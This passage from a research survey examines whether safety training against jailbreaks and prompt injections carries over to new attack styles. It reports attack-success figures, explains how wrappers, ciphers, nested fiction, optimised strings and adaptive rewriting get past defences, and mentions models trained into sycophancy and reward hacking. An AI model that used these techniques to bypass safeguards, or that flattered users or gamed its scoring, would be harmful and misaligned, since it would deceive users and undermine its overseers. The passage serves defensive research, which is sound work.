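In another experiment, training on one phrase transferred to similar ones. Gautam and colleagues fine-tuned models on harmful advice, always with a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) that described the bad behaviour. The models behaved well by default, but in the main test, which used advice on extreme sports, restoring the prompt made 29% to 40% of their responses misaligned. BCT with fewer than 200 examples lowered this to near zero. It also kept misalignment to 3% or less on paraphrases of the system prompt and on indirect prompts that never stated the bad trait. On two other kinds of harmful advice, the main remaining failures came from a general instruction to be malicious, which is less similar to the training phrase.

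All of these tests used fixed prompts, without an attacker adapting them to the trained model.

### When the clean answer is wrong

Consistency training can spread bad behavior as well as good. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) fine-tuned models with 7 to 20 billion parameters to misbehave in specific ways, then applied ACT and BCT. In models that were already sycophantic, ACT raised the sycophancy rate by an average of 18.8 percentage points and BCT by 10.0. ACT reduced sycophancy in only 2 of 20 runs. BCT reduced it in 7 of 20, which is not clearly different from chance.

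Other faults became less common. Reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored, fell by 55.2 points with ACT and 48.5 with BCT. Broad misbehaviour learned from narrow harmful training fell by about 17 points with each method. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training tends to remove behaviour that varies with the prompt and strengthen behaviour that stays the same. Sycophantic answers followed a rigid pattern of praise and agreement, whereas reward hacking took many forms.

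They say their sycophancy results differ from those of Irpan and colleagues because their models' answers to clean prompts were often already sycophantic. This is a little puzzling, since their example of a clean prompt only asks for the greatest common divisor of two numbers and offers no opinion to agree with. The models may have learned a habit of agreement that affected their answers more widely, but the averages aren't enough to tell whether they did.

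To keep unsafe answers out of the training set, Irpan and colleagues trained only on requests that the model refused in clean form. This filter also leaves out harmful requests that the model already answers without a jailbreak. In the MLCommons benchmark, models gave unsafe responses to 11.08% of clean prompts, so even if they had treated every wrapped prompt exactly like its clean version, the attack success rate would have fallen only to that level.

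## Whether new jailbreak styles share structure with old ones

Training a model on wrapped prompts can prepare it for jailbreaks that nobody has written yet only if those jailbreaks resemble old ones in ways that make the training carry over. New jailbreaks might reuse old techniques, or they might look very different but have the same effect inside the model.

### Two views of what attackers can still invent

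The optimistic argument about techniques has two premises and a conclusion:

1. New jailbreaks mostly recombine a limited stock of techniques.
2. A model that trains on varied combinations of these techniques learns to resist other combinations of them.
3. The model will therefore resist most jailbreaks in styles it has never seen.

The conclusion depends on both premises, because a jailbreak made entirely of familiar techniques can still succeed if the model has only learned to resist those techniques when they are used individually.

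Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) give a reason to doubt the first premise. *Enhancing Model Defense Against Jailbreaks with Proactive Safety Reasoning* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) summarises their account, which traces jailbreaks to two weaknesses in safety training. One is that an attacker can use a model's training to follow instructions against its training to refuse. The other is that safety training does not cover everything the model can do. For example, a model may learn to understand a rare language or an encoded message in pretraining, but its safety training may contain no harmful requests in that form.

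If this is right, the number of jailbreak techniques grows as the model learns to read new forms of text, because each form is another way to write a harmful request. The optimistic argument then holds only if safety training also covers these new forms.

### A dictionary of techniques

In *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested the first premise on 32 papers about jailbreaks, which the project page dates from November 2022 to November 2024. An automated pipeline identified the techniques that turned each plain harmful request into a jailbreak. These techniques, which the researchers call skills, fall into broad categories such as deception, framing and obfuscation. The pipeline extracted 16,901 skills, many of them variations on the same idea.

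Dabas and colleagues then compressed the skills into a dictionary of about 397 basic ones, called primitives. Dictionary learning describes each item as a weighted sum of a few entries from a shared list:

skill ≈ w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₃₉₇d₃₉₇, with most of the weights equal to zero

Here dₖ is the vector for the k-th primitive and wₖ is its weight. For example, a skill that involves an invented expert might be mostly false authority with some role-play. Language models wrote a readable description of each primitive.

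Dabas and colleagues built a dictionary of primitives from attacks that appeared before 15 August 2024, then used it to describe the skills in later attacks. Describing a later skill took only five to seven primitives on average. As they built the dictionary from more attacks, its descriptions of unseen skills improved and then levelled off, which they interpret as a sign that attackers are producing less and less that is new.

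The evidence supports the first premise, but only for a short period. The later attacks come from papers spanning about three months, written by people who knew the earlier work and often built on it. Published papers may also not include techniques that only work on models more capable than those available in 2024.

There are about 80 billion ways to choose five primitives from a dictionary of 397, even before setting their weights, so the dictionary might describe many harmless prompts as well as it describes jailbreaks. Comparing the two would show how much of the fit is specific to jailbreaks.

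Being able to describe a new technique in terms of old ones also doesn't show that a model will treat them alike. In the translation experiments, training on swaps of adjacent letters barely helped with full scrambles, although a full scramble is a longer series of those swaps.

### Training on combinations

Dabas and colleagues used the dictionary to develop Adversarial Skill Compositional Training (ASCoT). It selects several primitives and rewrites a plain harmful request to combine them. The model then trains on many such combinations instead of copies of known jailbreaks.

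ASCoT substantially improved the resistance of two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Zephyr-7B, to unseen attacks, including ones spread over several messages, and kept over-refusal low. The open ASCoT model was competitive with Claude Sonnet 4 in its thinking mode and did better than OpenAI's o4-mini on most families of attack, with similar over-refusal. These 2025 commercial models differ from the open one in many other ways, so this comparison is weak evidence about the training method.

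Comparisons between versions of ASCoT are more informative. Dabas and colleagues found that covering more skills was important and that adding more data wasn't enough by itself. They also found that a model needed to train on deeper combinations of skills to resist more complex attacks.

The need for deeper combinations is relevant to the second premise. If the model were exactly invariant to each single skill, it would also be invariant to their combinations. In practice, it seems to need examples of skills used together, and no training set can include every combination. The 397 primitives form 78,606 pairs and more than 10 million sets of three. ASCoT therefore depends on the model generalising from a small sample of combinations, and its results on later attacks suggest that the model can do this to a useful extent.

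### How much variety adds

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, tested variety more directly. Their model drafts a short summary of its intended answer, checks the summary against a safety policy, then answers or refuses. They reason that a wrapper may disguise a harmful request, but the drafted answer will usually still look harmful. The training set, ReSA, has 80,426 examples covering both harmful and harmless requests. About 63,000 come from WildJailbreak, an existing collection, and most of the rest come from three other jailbreak methods.

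A model trained on the full set, which included three added jailbreak methods, resisted TAP and ReNeLLM better than a model trained on the WildJailbreak examples alone. Neither training set contained TAP or ReNeLLM. This supports training on varied jailbreaks, but the full set also had about 17,000 more examples. TAP is also similar to PAIR, one of the three added methods, since both use a second language model to search for a prompt that works.

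The table gives attack success rates for Llama-3.1-8B, as judged by an automated safety classifier. The fourth column is for a model trained on 262,000 WildJailbreak examples without the drafting and checking steps.

| Attack | In the ReSA training set | No added training | WildJailbreak training | ReSA training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Yes | 73.8% | 67.1% | 30.4% |
| PAP | Yes | 35.1% | 24.0% | 3.2% |
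| TAP | No | 57.5% | 39.6% | 15.0% |
| ReNeLLM | No | 33.9% | 32.3% | 11.8% |
| DeepInception | No | 47.6% | 1.6% | 0.6% |

How well WildJailbreak training transferred depended on the jailbreak method. It stopped almost all DeepInception attacks, which hide requests in nested fiction, but hardly changed the success rate of ReNeLLM, which rewrites requests and places them in other scenarios.

After ReSA training, PAIR still succeeded twice as often as TAP, even though the training set included PAIR but not TAP. Both methods tune their prompts to the model under attack. Including a method in training is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous it remains.

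Cao and colleagues also found that training another small model on 500 randomly chosen examples worked about as well as training it on the full set. This fits ASCoT's finding that coverage matters more than quantity, because a random sample can keep much of the variety while removing most of the repetition. However, the model made 15 passes through the smaller set, compared with 2 through the full set.

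Yang and colleagues also trained models to reason before answering, by summarising the intent of the request and deciding whether it falls into a harmful category. They trained the models on requests reworded in slang, dialect and various persuasive styles, and report near-zero attack success across 26 types of attack. However, the examples that guided the rewording came from SORRY-Bench, which also supplied some of the test attacks, so many of the 26 types were probably not new to the models.

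### Training without any jailbreaks

*AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) raises the question of whether training needs wrapped prompts at all. The method leaves a model's weights unchanged and learns when to strengthen or weaken the output of a fifth of its attention heads, the parts that carry information between tokens. The main experiment used just 30 training prompts, half of them harmful.

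Obidov and colleagues varied the harmful half and tested five models on 2,115 new harmful prompts, including plain requests and eight kinds of attack. The table shows the models' average rejection rate for harmful prompts and their average over-refusal.

| Harmful prompts in training | Harmful prompts rejected | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 71.2% | 8.6% |
| 15 plain requests | 96.44% | 10.32% |
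| 15 GCG prompts | 97.18% | 11.44% |
| 15 human-written jailbreaks | 98.32% | 11.12% |
| 5 of each | 96.58% | 10.08% |

Training on all three kinds raised the rejection rate by 25 points over no defence, but by only 0.14 points over training on plain requests alone. Without the plain-request baseline, nearly all of the improvement would have seemed to come from augmentation.

Training on plain requests, without any jailbreaks, helped models reject even fluent jailbreaks. The average rejection rate for PAIR prompts rose from 48.9% to 93.8%. The DeepSeek model rejected 93.2% of human-written jailbreaks after training on plain requests, but only 72.8% after training on the mixture, even though a third of the mixture's harmful examples were human-written jailbreaks.

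One explanation is that the training strengthened refusal without making the model ignore wrappers. Suppose a model refuses when an internal score is above zero. A plain harmful request scores 2, and a role-play wrapper lowers the score by 3, so the wrapped request scores −1 and the model answers it. If training raises the score for every harmful request by 3, the plain request scores 5 and the wrapped one scores 2. The model now refuses both, but the wrapper still lowers the score by 3. A wrapper that lowered it by 6 would bring the score back to −1, and the model would answer.

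If this explanation is right, augmentation mainly helps against wrappers strong enough to overcome the added margin. The results for human-written jailbreaks are consistent with that. Training with them rather than with plain requests cut the share of harmful prompts that the models failed to reject from 3.56% to 1.68%, but slightly increased over-refusal.

There are good reasons not to drop augmentation based on this experiment. Six of the eight attacks use computer-optimised text, so the average gives one broad style a lot of weight. The rejection rate also fell to about 85% when GCG and PAIR attackers tuned their prompts to the defended models.

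The result may also be specific to AttentionSwitch. Ordinary fine-tuning on the original mixture of 30 prompts achieved nearly the same rejection rate, 96.14%, but the models gave helpful responses to only 24.64% of harmless instructions. A larger experiment in the next table, which used ordinary fine-tuning on plain requests, had much weaker results.

### A common effect inside the model

Two jailbreaks that use entirely different techniques can still change the model's internal activations in the same way. A developer could then train the model to withstand that change without knowing which prompts will cause it.

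Yu, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, found evidence of such an effect in three open models. They worked with the refusal feature, a direction in the model's hidden states:

refusal feature = average hidden state for harmful requests − average hidden state for harmless ones

To remove the feature, they replace the part of a hidden state that lies along this direction with its average value for harmless requests. Suppose the direction is the first of two axes, a harmful request has the hidden state (4, 3), and harmless requests average 1 on the first axis. Removing the feature changes the state to (1, 3). The model keeps its other information about the request but loses its main sign that the request is harmful.

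Yu and colleagues used GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and human-written jailbreaks to attack the models with 400 harmful requests. On average, successful prompts from all four methods shifted the hidden states away from the refusal feature by much more than expected by chance. When the researchers reset the feature to its usual value for harmful requests, the attacks almost always failed.

This is good evidence that the four methods have a common effect, but the effect may come late in the process. The analysis included only successful jailbreaks, which all have to weaken whatever makes the model refuse, and different wrappers could still do that in different ways. Resetting the feature might also make a model refuse harmless requests, so the attacks' failure after the reset doesn't prove that they all work mainly by suppressing that feature.

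Latent adversarial training searches for a damaging change to the hidden states instead of the input, and trains the model to refuse despite it. In general form, it minimises

average over harmful requests of [maximum refusal loss at h + δ, over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε]

If the model learned to refuse harmful requests under every change to its hidden states up to a maximum size, it would also resist any jailbreak wrapper that changed them by no more than that, even one that nobody had thought of. A wrapper with a larger effect could still succeed.

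Yu and colleagues' method, ReFAT, skips this search and removes the refusal feature during some training steps, so the model has to learn other ways to recognise a harmful request. ReFAT takes about a tenth of the computation of latent adversarial training. The model trains on plain harmful requests with refusals and harmless requests with helpful answers, so all four kinds of jailbreak in the test are new to it.

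The table gives attack success rates averaged over the four methods. Ordinary refusal training uses the same data as ReFAT but leaves the refusal feature in place.

| Training | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 16.6% | 70.9% | 34.8% |
| Ordinary refusal training | 16.5% | 41.6% | 26.5% |
| Latent adversarial training | 9.0% | – | – |
| ReFAT | 7.8% | 18.4% | 9.2% |

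Training on plain requests alone did not lower Llama's average attack success here, unlike in the AttentionSwitch results. Removing the refusal feature during training lowered attack success by a further 9 points on Llama, 23 on Mistral and 17 on Gemma. Because the training data were the same, these differences fairly measure what the internal perturbation added. Models trained with ReFAT also answered at least as many harmless requests that sound harmful as models given ordinary refusal training. The comparison with latent adversarial training is less controlled because it uses a model released by other researchers.

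Some attacks still worked, and Yu and colleagues noticed that the successful GCG prompts often led the model to respond in another language or an under-represented variety of English. They had calculated the refusal feature from instructions unlike these, and they recommend a more varied set. This matches the 2023 diagnosis, since the model could respond in ways that its safety training didn't cover. Working with activations reduces the need for examples of jailbreaks, but the developer must still choose which requests define the refusal feature.

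*Steering Beyond the Support* describes a method that searches for directions leading from the activations of refused harmful requests towards a jailbroken state, instead of relying on one fixed direction. A separate steering mechanism then learns to push these simulated jailbroken states back towards refusal while leaving harmless requests alone. Although the training used no jailbreak prompts, attack success was mostly below 5% across three models and six families of jailbreak. As training went on, the simulated states covered more of the space that real jailbreaks occupied, which helps to explain the transfer. A new style of jailbreak could still produce activations outside that space.

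### Classifiers that fail on new methods

If all jailbreaks affected a model's activations in the same way, a classifier trained to recognise some jailbreaks from those activations should recognise the rest. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* tested this with probes, the small classifiers that, as noted earlier, transfer poorly. Kirch and colleagues applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests. The probes used a model's hidden states at the end of a prompt to predict whether the jailbreak would succeed.

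When the training data included every jailbreak method, the probes were more than 80% accurate on three of the five models and at least 70% on the other two. When each of the ten most successful methods was held out in turn, average accuracy on the held-out method ranged from 41% to 79%, depending on the model and the kind of probe. Random guessing would score about 50%.

The results were best on Ministral, a model without specific safety training. On several of the others, the probes didn't reliably detect new kinds of jailbreak. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreak methods exploit different features of the model, though they accept that there might be a universal feature their probes couldn't detect.

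These results seem to conflict with those of Yu and colleagues because the two experiments measure different things. Yu and colleagues compared the same requests before and after a successful attack. A probe instead has to separate successful jailbreaks from failed ones, and it can do so by learning which jailbreak methods in its training data usually work. This doesn't help with a new method, and it can mislead the probe if the new method resembles one that usually fails.

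Kirch and colleagues also used their probes to adjust the models' activations. Adjustments with the most effective kind of probe cut the models' average rate of compliance with 100 plain harmful requests from 21.0% to 4.8%. The probes therefore captured features that affect refusal, even though they often couldn't predict whether a new jailbreak method would succeed. It may be easier to train a model to withstand a common internal effect than to build a detector for new jailbreaks, but Kirch and colleagues didn't test the adjusted models on the omitted methods.

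### Harmful requests in ordinary words

Some prompts get past safety training without any obvious technique. In *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?* (2025), Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues tested models with ordinary questions related to a harmful one that the model refuses. They used language models to generate the questions, but didn't ask for jailbreaks or adjust the questions to the model under test.

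The attack success rate was 82% on GPT-4 and 93% on GPT-3.5, comparable to or better than the leading attacks on a public benchmark. Both models are now old, so these figures don't describe current assistants, but they show that safety training at the time depended heavily on how a request was worded. Like other fluent jailbreaks, the questions also remained largely effective against SmoothLLM.

Part of the high success rate may come from the number of attempts, because each original question led to many new ones. The new questions could also include details missing from the original, so they weren't always exact paraphrases. Addepalli and colleagues count a question as related if it is close enough to the original in an embedding space:

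1 − cos(embedding of the original, embedding of the new question) < ε

Two questions can meet this condition and still ask for different things. Some of the failures may therefore come from topics that safety training did not cover, and only the rest would be failures of invariance.

These prompts are a problem for the optimistic argument, which depends on jailbreaks adding something to a request. A dictionary of deception, framing and obfuscation is of little use for describing a plainly worded question. ASCoT might still help if it makes the model rely more on meaning, but a developer would need to test it on ordinary rewordings as well as on new combinations of skills. Methods that assess the request's intent or the drafted answer seem better suited to such prompts because they don't depend on detecting something added to the request.

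### Weak spots that differ between training runs

Models can also differ in which combinations of familiar techniques work on them. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, using 150 small models of 1 billion parameters each. They pretrained three models separately on each of 25 datasets, then made two versions of each model by running the same safety training with the examples in different orders.

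The study sampled 20 responses from each model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and recorded how often the model failed to refuse. It then calculated how closely these rates matched between pairs of models, correcting for sampling noise.

| What the two models share | Correlation | Same template works best on both |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run | 0.984 | 67% |
| The same pretraining data, but separate runs | 0.811 | 27% |
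| Neither the run nor the data | 0.779 | – |

The last column compares 91 jailbreak templates, each of which can be used with many requests. Repeating pretraining on the same data usually changed which template was most effective. Changing the data as well made little further difference to which prompts worked, but it had a larger effect on how often a model failed overall.

Changing the safety data had no visible effect on this pattern. Chang and colleagues replaced the harmful and harmless examples in the models' fine-tuning data with examples from other public collections. The gap between the correlation within a run and the correlation across runs was 0.178, compared with 0.175 with the original data. Different safety data might still change which prompts work on a particular model.

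A correlation of about 0.8 between unrelated runs means that much of what makes a jailbreak effective is the same for all these models. Some templates are stronger than others, and some requests are harder to refuse. When Chang and colleagues removed these two effects from a subset of the prompts, the gap between same-run and separate-run pairs grew from 0.210 to 0.525. The runs therefore differ mainly in which combinations of template and request succeed.

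Attackers may thus draw on a limited set of techniques, while different combinations of them break different models. The models in this study are far smaller than deployed assistants. But if the pattern holds at larger sizes, developers can't rely on the combinations that broke a previous model to find the weaknesses of a new one.

The same variation makes small comparisons of training methods less reliable. When one template led another by 10 to 20 percentage points on one model, the order reversed about 25% of the time on a model from a separate run, compared with 2% on a model from the same run. A finding that training protects better against one style than another could likewise be specific to the model tested. The experiments with ASCoT, ReSA and AttentionSwitch each used two to five base models and did not repeat pretraining runs, so the differences they report between individual attacks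 are less certain than the overall improvements.

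## Deployed models and attackers who adapt

Most of the jailbreaks and injections in the experiments so far did not change in response to the defence. A person attacking a deployed assistant can see which prompts fail, change them and try again. Developers therefore also need to test models against an adaptive attacker, who adjusts the attack to the defence.

### An average and a search

Let s(gx) be 1 if attack g makes the model do what the attacker wants with request x, and 0 if it doesn't. Fixed and adaptive tests measure different quantities:

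fixed test = average of s(gx) over requests x and a list of attacks g drawn once, in advance

adaptive test = average over requests x of [maximum of s(gx) over the attacks g tried within a budget B]

In an adaptive test, the attacker chooses each attempt after seeing how earlier ones failed, so the attempts depend on the model. An attack on a request counts as successful if any attempt works. The success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the attacker's budget, which may be a number of attempts, hours of work or a sum of money.

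VentureBeat reports test results from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a model released in February 2026. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single prompt injection succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. After 200 attempts, at least one had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. If the attempts had been independent, eight would have been enough to reach 79% (1 − 0.822⁸), so some targets must have been much harder to break than others. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

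Fixed and adaptive tests can rank defences differently. Suppose defence A fails on 1% of possible rewordings and defence B on 5%, so A looks better in a fixed test. If rewordings that almost break A get partly compliant answers, an attacker can use those answers to find the 1% that work. B might flatly refuse every rewording that doesn't break it, so the attacker would have to guess and could take longer to break B than A.

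*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that adaptive evaluation overturned many published results for defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) concludes from this that a detector that scores 10% better on a fixed benchmark is typically no harder for an adaptive attacker to evade.

Recent commercial models show a similar gap. AI4I (2026), an Italian research institute, tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 with about 50,000 fixed disguises each, in familiar styles such as ciphers and role-play. These succeeded at most 0.2% of the time. Nearly all the confirmed jailbreaks came from attacks in which another model rewrote the prompt after a refusal. These usually succeeded within one or two rewrites.

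### Prompt-injection training as augmentation

Training against prompt injection is a form of data augmentation. *StruQ* (2024) uses a front end that puts trusted instructions in one marked part of the input and outside material, such as a web page, in another. It trains the model on examples, some of which have an extra instruction in the outside material, but the target is always the answer to the original instruction. *SecAlign* (2024) also gives the model an answer to the injected instruction and trains it to prefer the answer to the original one.

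*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) describes SecAlign's training recipe, which takes injected instructions from unrelated examples and places them at random positions. About 90% of these instructions have no disguise, and the other 10% follow a fake reply that makes the user's task look finished. The recipe leaves out other formats, such as strings generated by an optimisation program and text telling the model to disregard its earlier instructions.

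StruQ's models resisted a wide range of hand-written injections, including some that people adapted to the defence, but optimised strings still often worked. In SecAlign's tests, such strings succeeded in 89% and 97% of attempts against two undefended models. They succeeded against SecAlign less than a quarter as often as against StruQ, so some of SecAlign's protection extended to a type of attack missing from its training.

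*A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) argues that many evaluations of these defences use too few attacks, because an attacker can choose any attack and needs only one to succeed. It reports several cases in which attacks tailored to a recent defence made that defence much less effective.

### Five reasoning models and a trained attacker

Shah and colleagues tested whether consistency training could also protect against injection, using five open reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. BCT trains a model on its own answers to clean prompts, and here those answers included the chain of thought. ACT, which matches internal activations, was applied to only about six tokens, the formatting that ends the user's turn and opens the model's.

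Each model trained on 500 pairs made with SecAlign's recipe and 500 ordinary instructions without injections. For the ordinary instructions, the "clean" and "wrapped" prompts were identical, so this part of the loss discouraged changes to normal behaviour.

Shah and colleagues tested the models on three benchmarks held out of training. OPI has 680 examples and five injection formats, and AlpacaFarm has 208 examples and four formats. Both include undisguised instructions and faked replies, two kinds of attack the models had trained on. SEP is a better test of transfer because its 1,000 examples use instructions to ignore the original task, placed at the start, middle or end of the material. On SEP, the attack success rate against Qwen3-8B fell from 73.9% to 2.7% with ACT and to 4.0% with BCT. The experiment had no control trained only on clean prompts, so some of this improvement could come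 from fine-tuning in general.

They then trained a separate attacker against each version of each model. The attacker was a small language model trained by reinforcement learning on about 19,000 attempts, and it was rewarded when the target obeyed the injected instruction. It then made eight attempts on each of 108 new AlpacaFarm examples, and an example counted as broken if any attempt worked. The table gives attack success rates on AlpacaFarm.

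| Model | Fixed: no defence | Fixed: ACT | Fixed: BCT | Adaptive: no defence | Adaptive: ACT | Adaptive: BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50.7% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 100% | 63.0% | 80.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.8% | 0.7% | 2.5% | 96.3% | 59.3% | 94.4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 90.6% | 34.2% | 17.8% | 90.9% | 49.5% | 42.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80.3% | 39.3% | 27.6% | 100% | 37.0% | 57.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 76.9% | 2.0% | 3.1% | 100% | 96.3% | 98.1% |

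The adaptive rates are higher partly because the attacker had eight attempts, while the fixed rates count only one. But this explains little of the increase for Qwen3-8B with BCT. Eight independent attempts with a 2.5% chance each would break only 18% of examples, and the trained attacker broke 94.4%.

On Gemma, both defences cut the success rate of fixed attacks to about 2 or 3%, but neither withstood adaptive attacks. A developer who tested only fixed attacks would have concluded that the problem was almost solved.

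On GPT-OSS-20B, BCT did better than ACT on all three fixed benchmarks but worse against the trained attacker. On OPI, one of the fixed benchmarks, attacks succeeded 4.4% of the time with BCT and 29.6% with ACT. The trained attacker succeeded 57.4% of the time with BCT and 37.0% with ACT.

The evidence for this reversal is weaker than it looks. Fixed attacks had succeeded against ACT 39.3% of the time on the same benchmark, slightly more often than the trained attacker did with eight tries (37.0%). An attacker who also tried the old formats would succeed at least that often, so 37.0% is only a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve and probably understates the worst case.

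GPT-OSS also stayed more useful with BCT than with ACT. For 68.5% of examples with BCT and 39.8% with ACT, at least one of the model's eight attempts completed the user's task without obeying the injection. On ordinary OPI tasks without injections, its accuracy fell from 88.8% to 86.0% with BCT and to 72.1% with ACT.

BCT withstood adaptive attacks better than ACT on only one model, Phi-4-reasoning. There it also reduced accuracy on ordinary OPI tasks from 69.6% to 6.7%, which left an attacker little working behavior to divert. Across the five models, ACT lowered MMLU scores by 2 to 8 points, and BCT lowered them by 1 to 18.

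When Shah and colleagues applied SecAlign to Qwen3-8B, it reduced attack success on SEP only from 72.0% to 49.9%. They caution that this isn't a fair comparison, because SecAlign was designed for models without long chains of thought.

### Jailbreaks on the same models

For jailbreaks, each model trained on about 100 harmful requests paired with rewrites that had made the undefended model comply, plus 100 ordinary instructions. The rewrites came from PAIR or a similar procedure. The fixed test used 98 new requests rewritten in the same general way, so it covered new subjects but no new type of perturbation. A trained attacker then had 40 attempts at each request.

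| Model | Fixed: no defence | Fixed: ACT | Fixed: BCT | Adaptive: no defence | Adaptive: ACT | Adaptive: BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63.2% | 2.4% | 51.0% | 100% | 14% | 36% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6% | 0.0% | 18.4% | 100% | 0% | 30% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 30.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 97% | 0% | 15% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12.2% | 4.5% | 0.0% | 94% | 1% | 1% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 73.5% | 11.2% | 14.3% | 88% | 33% | 57% |

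ACT did much better here than in Irpan and colleagues' tests on Gemini, where BCT was far ahead. Shah and colleagues suggest that BCT teaches a reasoning model to link safe answers with safe reasoning, while ACT takes effect before the reasoning begins. To test this, they replaced the defended models' reasoning with compliant reasoning from the undefended versions. The ACT models still refused at least 98% of the time, but most of the BCT models lost their protection.

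This is transfer to a held-out type of attack, because the training contained no replaced reasoning. It is compatible with Gautam and colleagues' finding that ACT learns nothing from training on attacks that supply the opening of a response, because ACT learned to refuse from rewritten requests and still refused when the reasoning after the prompt was replaced.

ACT may have done this largely by strengthening refusal. Shah and colleagues measured the average direction in which ACT had shifted Qwen3-8B's activations, then shifted the original model's activations a large step in that direction. The model then refused every jailbreak, but also about 21% of harmless prompts. The same change had a less selective or only partial effect on the other models.

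MMLU scores fell by 3 to 8 points with ACT and by at most about 2.4 with BCT. MMLU is a weak test of over-refusal because its questions rarely resemble harmful requests. ACT's near-zero rates would be more convincing alongside a test on harmless requests that look like jailbreaks.

### Classifiers trained on varied prompts

Developers can also augment the training data of a separate classifier that blocks harmful prompts or responses, without changing the assistant's weights. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe such a system at Anthropic in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They listed permitted and forbidden kinds of content and had a language model generate examples of each. They then varied the examples by translation, paraphrase, known jailbreak techniques and combinations of these, and had another model write further attacks.

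Their main automated test is unusually relevant to transfer because its 5,681 jailbreak attempts used techniques and transformations missing from the training augmentation. Some of the jailbreaks were entirely new, and some were aimed at systems with classifiers. The assistant blocked 14% of the attempts on its own and more than 95% with the classifiers. Adding the classifiers increased refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%.

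We can't credit augmentation with most of that improvement, since the baseline had no classifier. In a separate experiment, Sharma and colleagues varied the number of transformations in training and found that using more of them usually helped. They chose the blocking thresholds using their collection of jailbreak attempts, which may have made the results slightly too favourable.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an earlier prototype and offered up to $15,000 for reporting a universal jailbreak, a method that works on most questions in a dangerous subject. An estimated 183 actively took part, and in more than 3,000 hours none found a single method that answered all ten target questions in enough detail. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so it would have been unusable. These attackers never tested the version with few false refusals, and its good result comes only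 from fixed tests.

Later testing found two kinds of attack that got past this generation of classifiers. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) responded in *Constitutional Classifiers++* by retraining the classifier and having it evaluate the response together with the prompt. To save computation, a lightweight probe first checks the assistant's internal activations and sends about 5.5% of ordinary traffic to the larger classifier.

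The table compares four versions. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that obtained sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. The last column gives computation relative to the earlier design.

| System | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Ordinary traffic refused | Relative computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100% |
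| Prompt and response judged together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Probe, then larger classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The savings in computation are large and clear, but the evidence for greater protection is weaker because attackers found so few vulnerabilities. At the earlier design's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Attackers also spent roughly 1,700 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. However, experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers, using automated tools and substantial effort.

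Cunningham and colleagues' probe looks for harmful content as the response appears, and differently disguised requests can lead to similar content. This may explain why it succeeded while Kirch and colleagues' probes, which judged only the prompt, failed on new jailbreak methods. The probe missed about 1.4% of jailbreaks from people whose attempts had never been used in classifier training. Combining it with a separate classifier worked even better because the two tended to make different mistakes.

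A low average refusal rate can hide high rates for particular groups of users. Anthropic gave Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers a wider "safety margin" than earlier models had. This catches more dangerous requests, but the company accepts that it also blocks more harmless ones, including a large fraction of low-risk security work. The blogger thezvi complains in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a "(sometimes comically) broad range" of biology questions gets switched to a weaker model.

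### Retraining after an attack appears

A developer who can't anticipate every jailbreak can retrain soon after seeing one. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) gave a defence one successful example from each of six jailbreak strategies. They used a language model to write up to 1,000 imitations per strategy, aimed at other harmful requests, then trained an input filter on both the imitations and harmless prompts.

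Averaged over three assistants, this reduced attack success by 99.6% on new prompts using the same strategies and by 93.6% on altered versions of those strategies. One alteration replaced the original ciphers with Morse code, and another put a harmful request inside a different kind of writing task. Peng and colleagues set the filter's threshold so that its refusal rate on their calibration data stayed the same, and refusals of ordinary prompts rose only slightly in the test.

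Much of the improvement came from the variety of the training examples. Training on repeated copies of the original examples left an average attack success rate of 12%, while training on the imitations lowered it to about 1.3%. The two training sets were the same size, so extra data alone can't explain the difference.

The filter had seen an example of every strategy before the test, so the 93.6% measures transfer to variants of those strategies, not to a seventh strategy. The attackers also didn't search for weaknesses in the retrained filter. A simpler defence that matched text patterns did nearly as well as the trained filter on known strategies but much worse on the variants, so a fast repair can look successful while covering little beyond the attacks it was built for.

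The method also depends on the developer noticing the first attack. Peng and colleagues assume that someone can identify a harmful response after the assistant has sent it. Real systems may detect an inconspicuous attack late or never, and people can keep using it until it is detected.

### Feeding automated attacks into training

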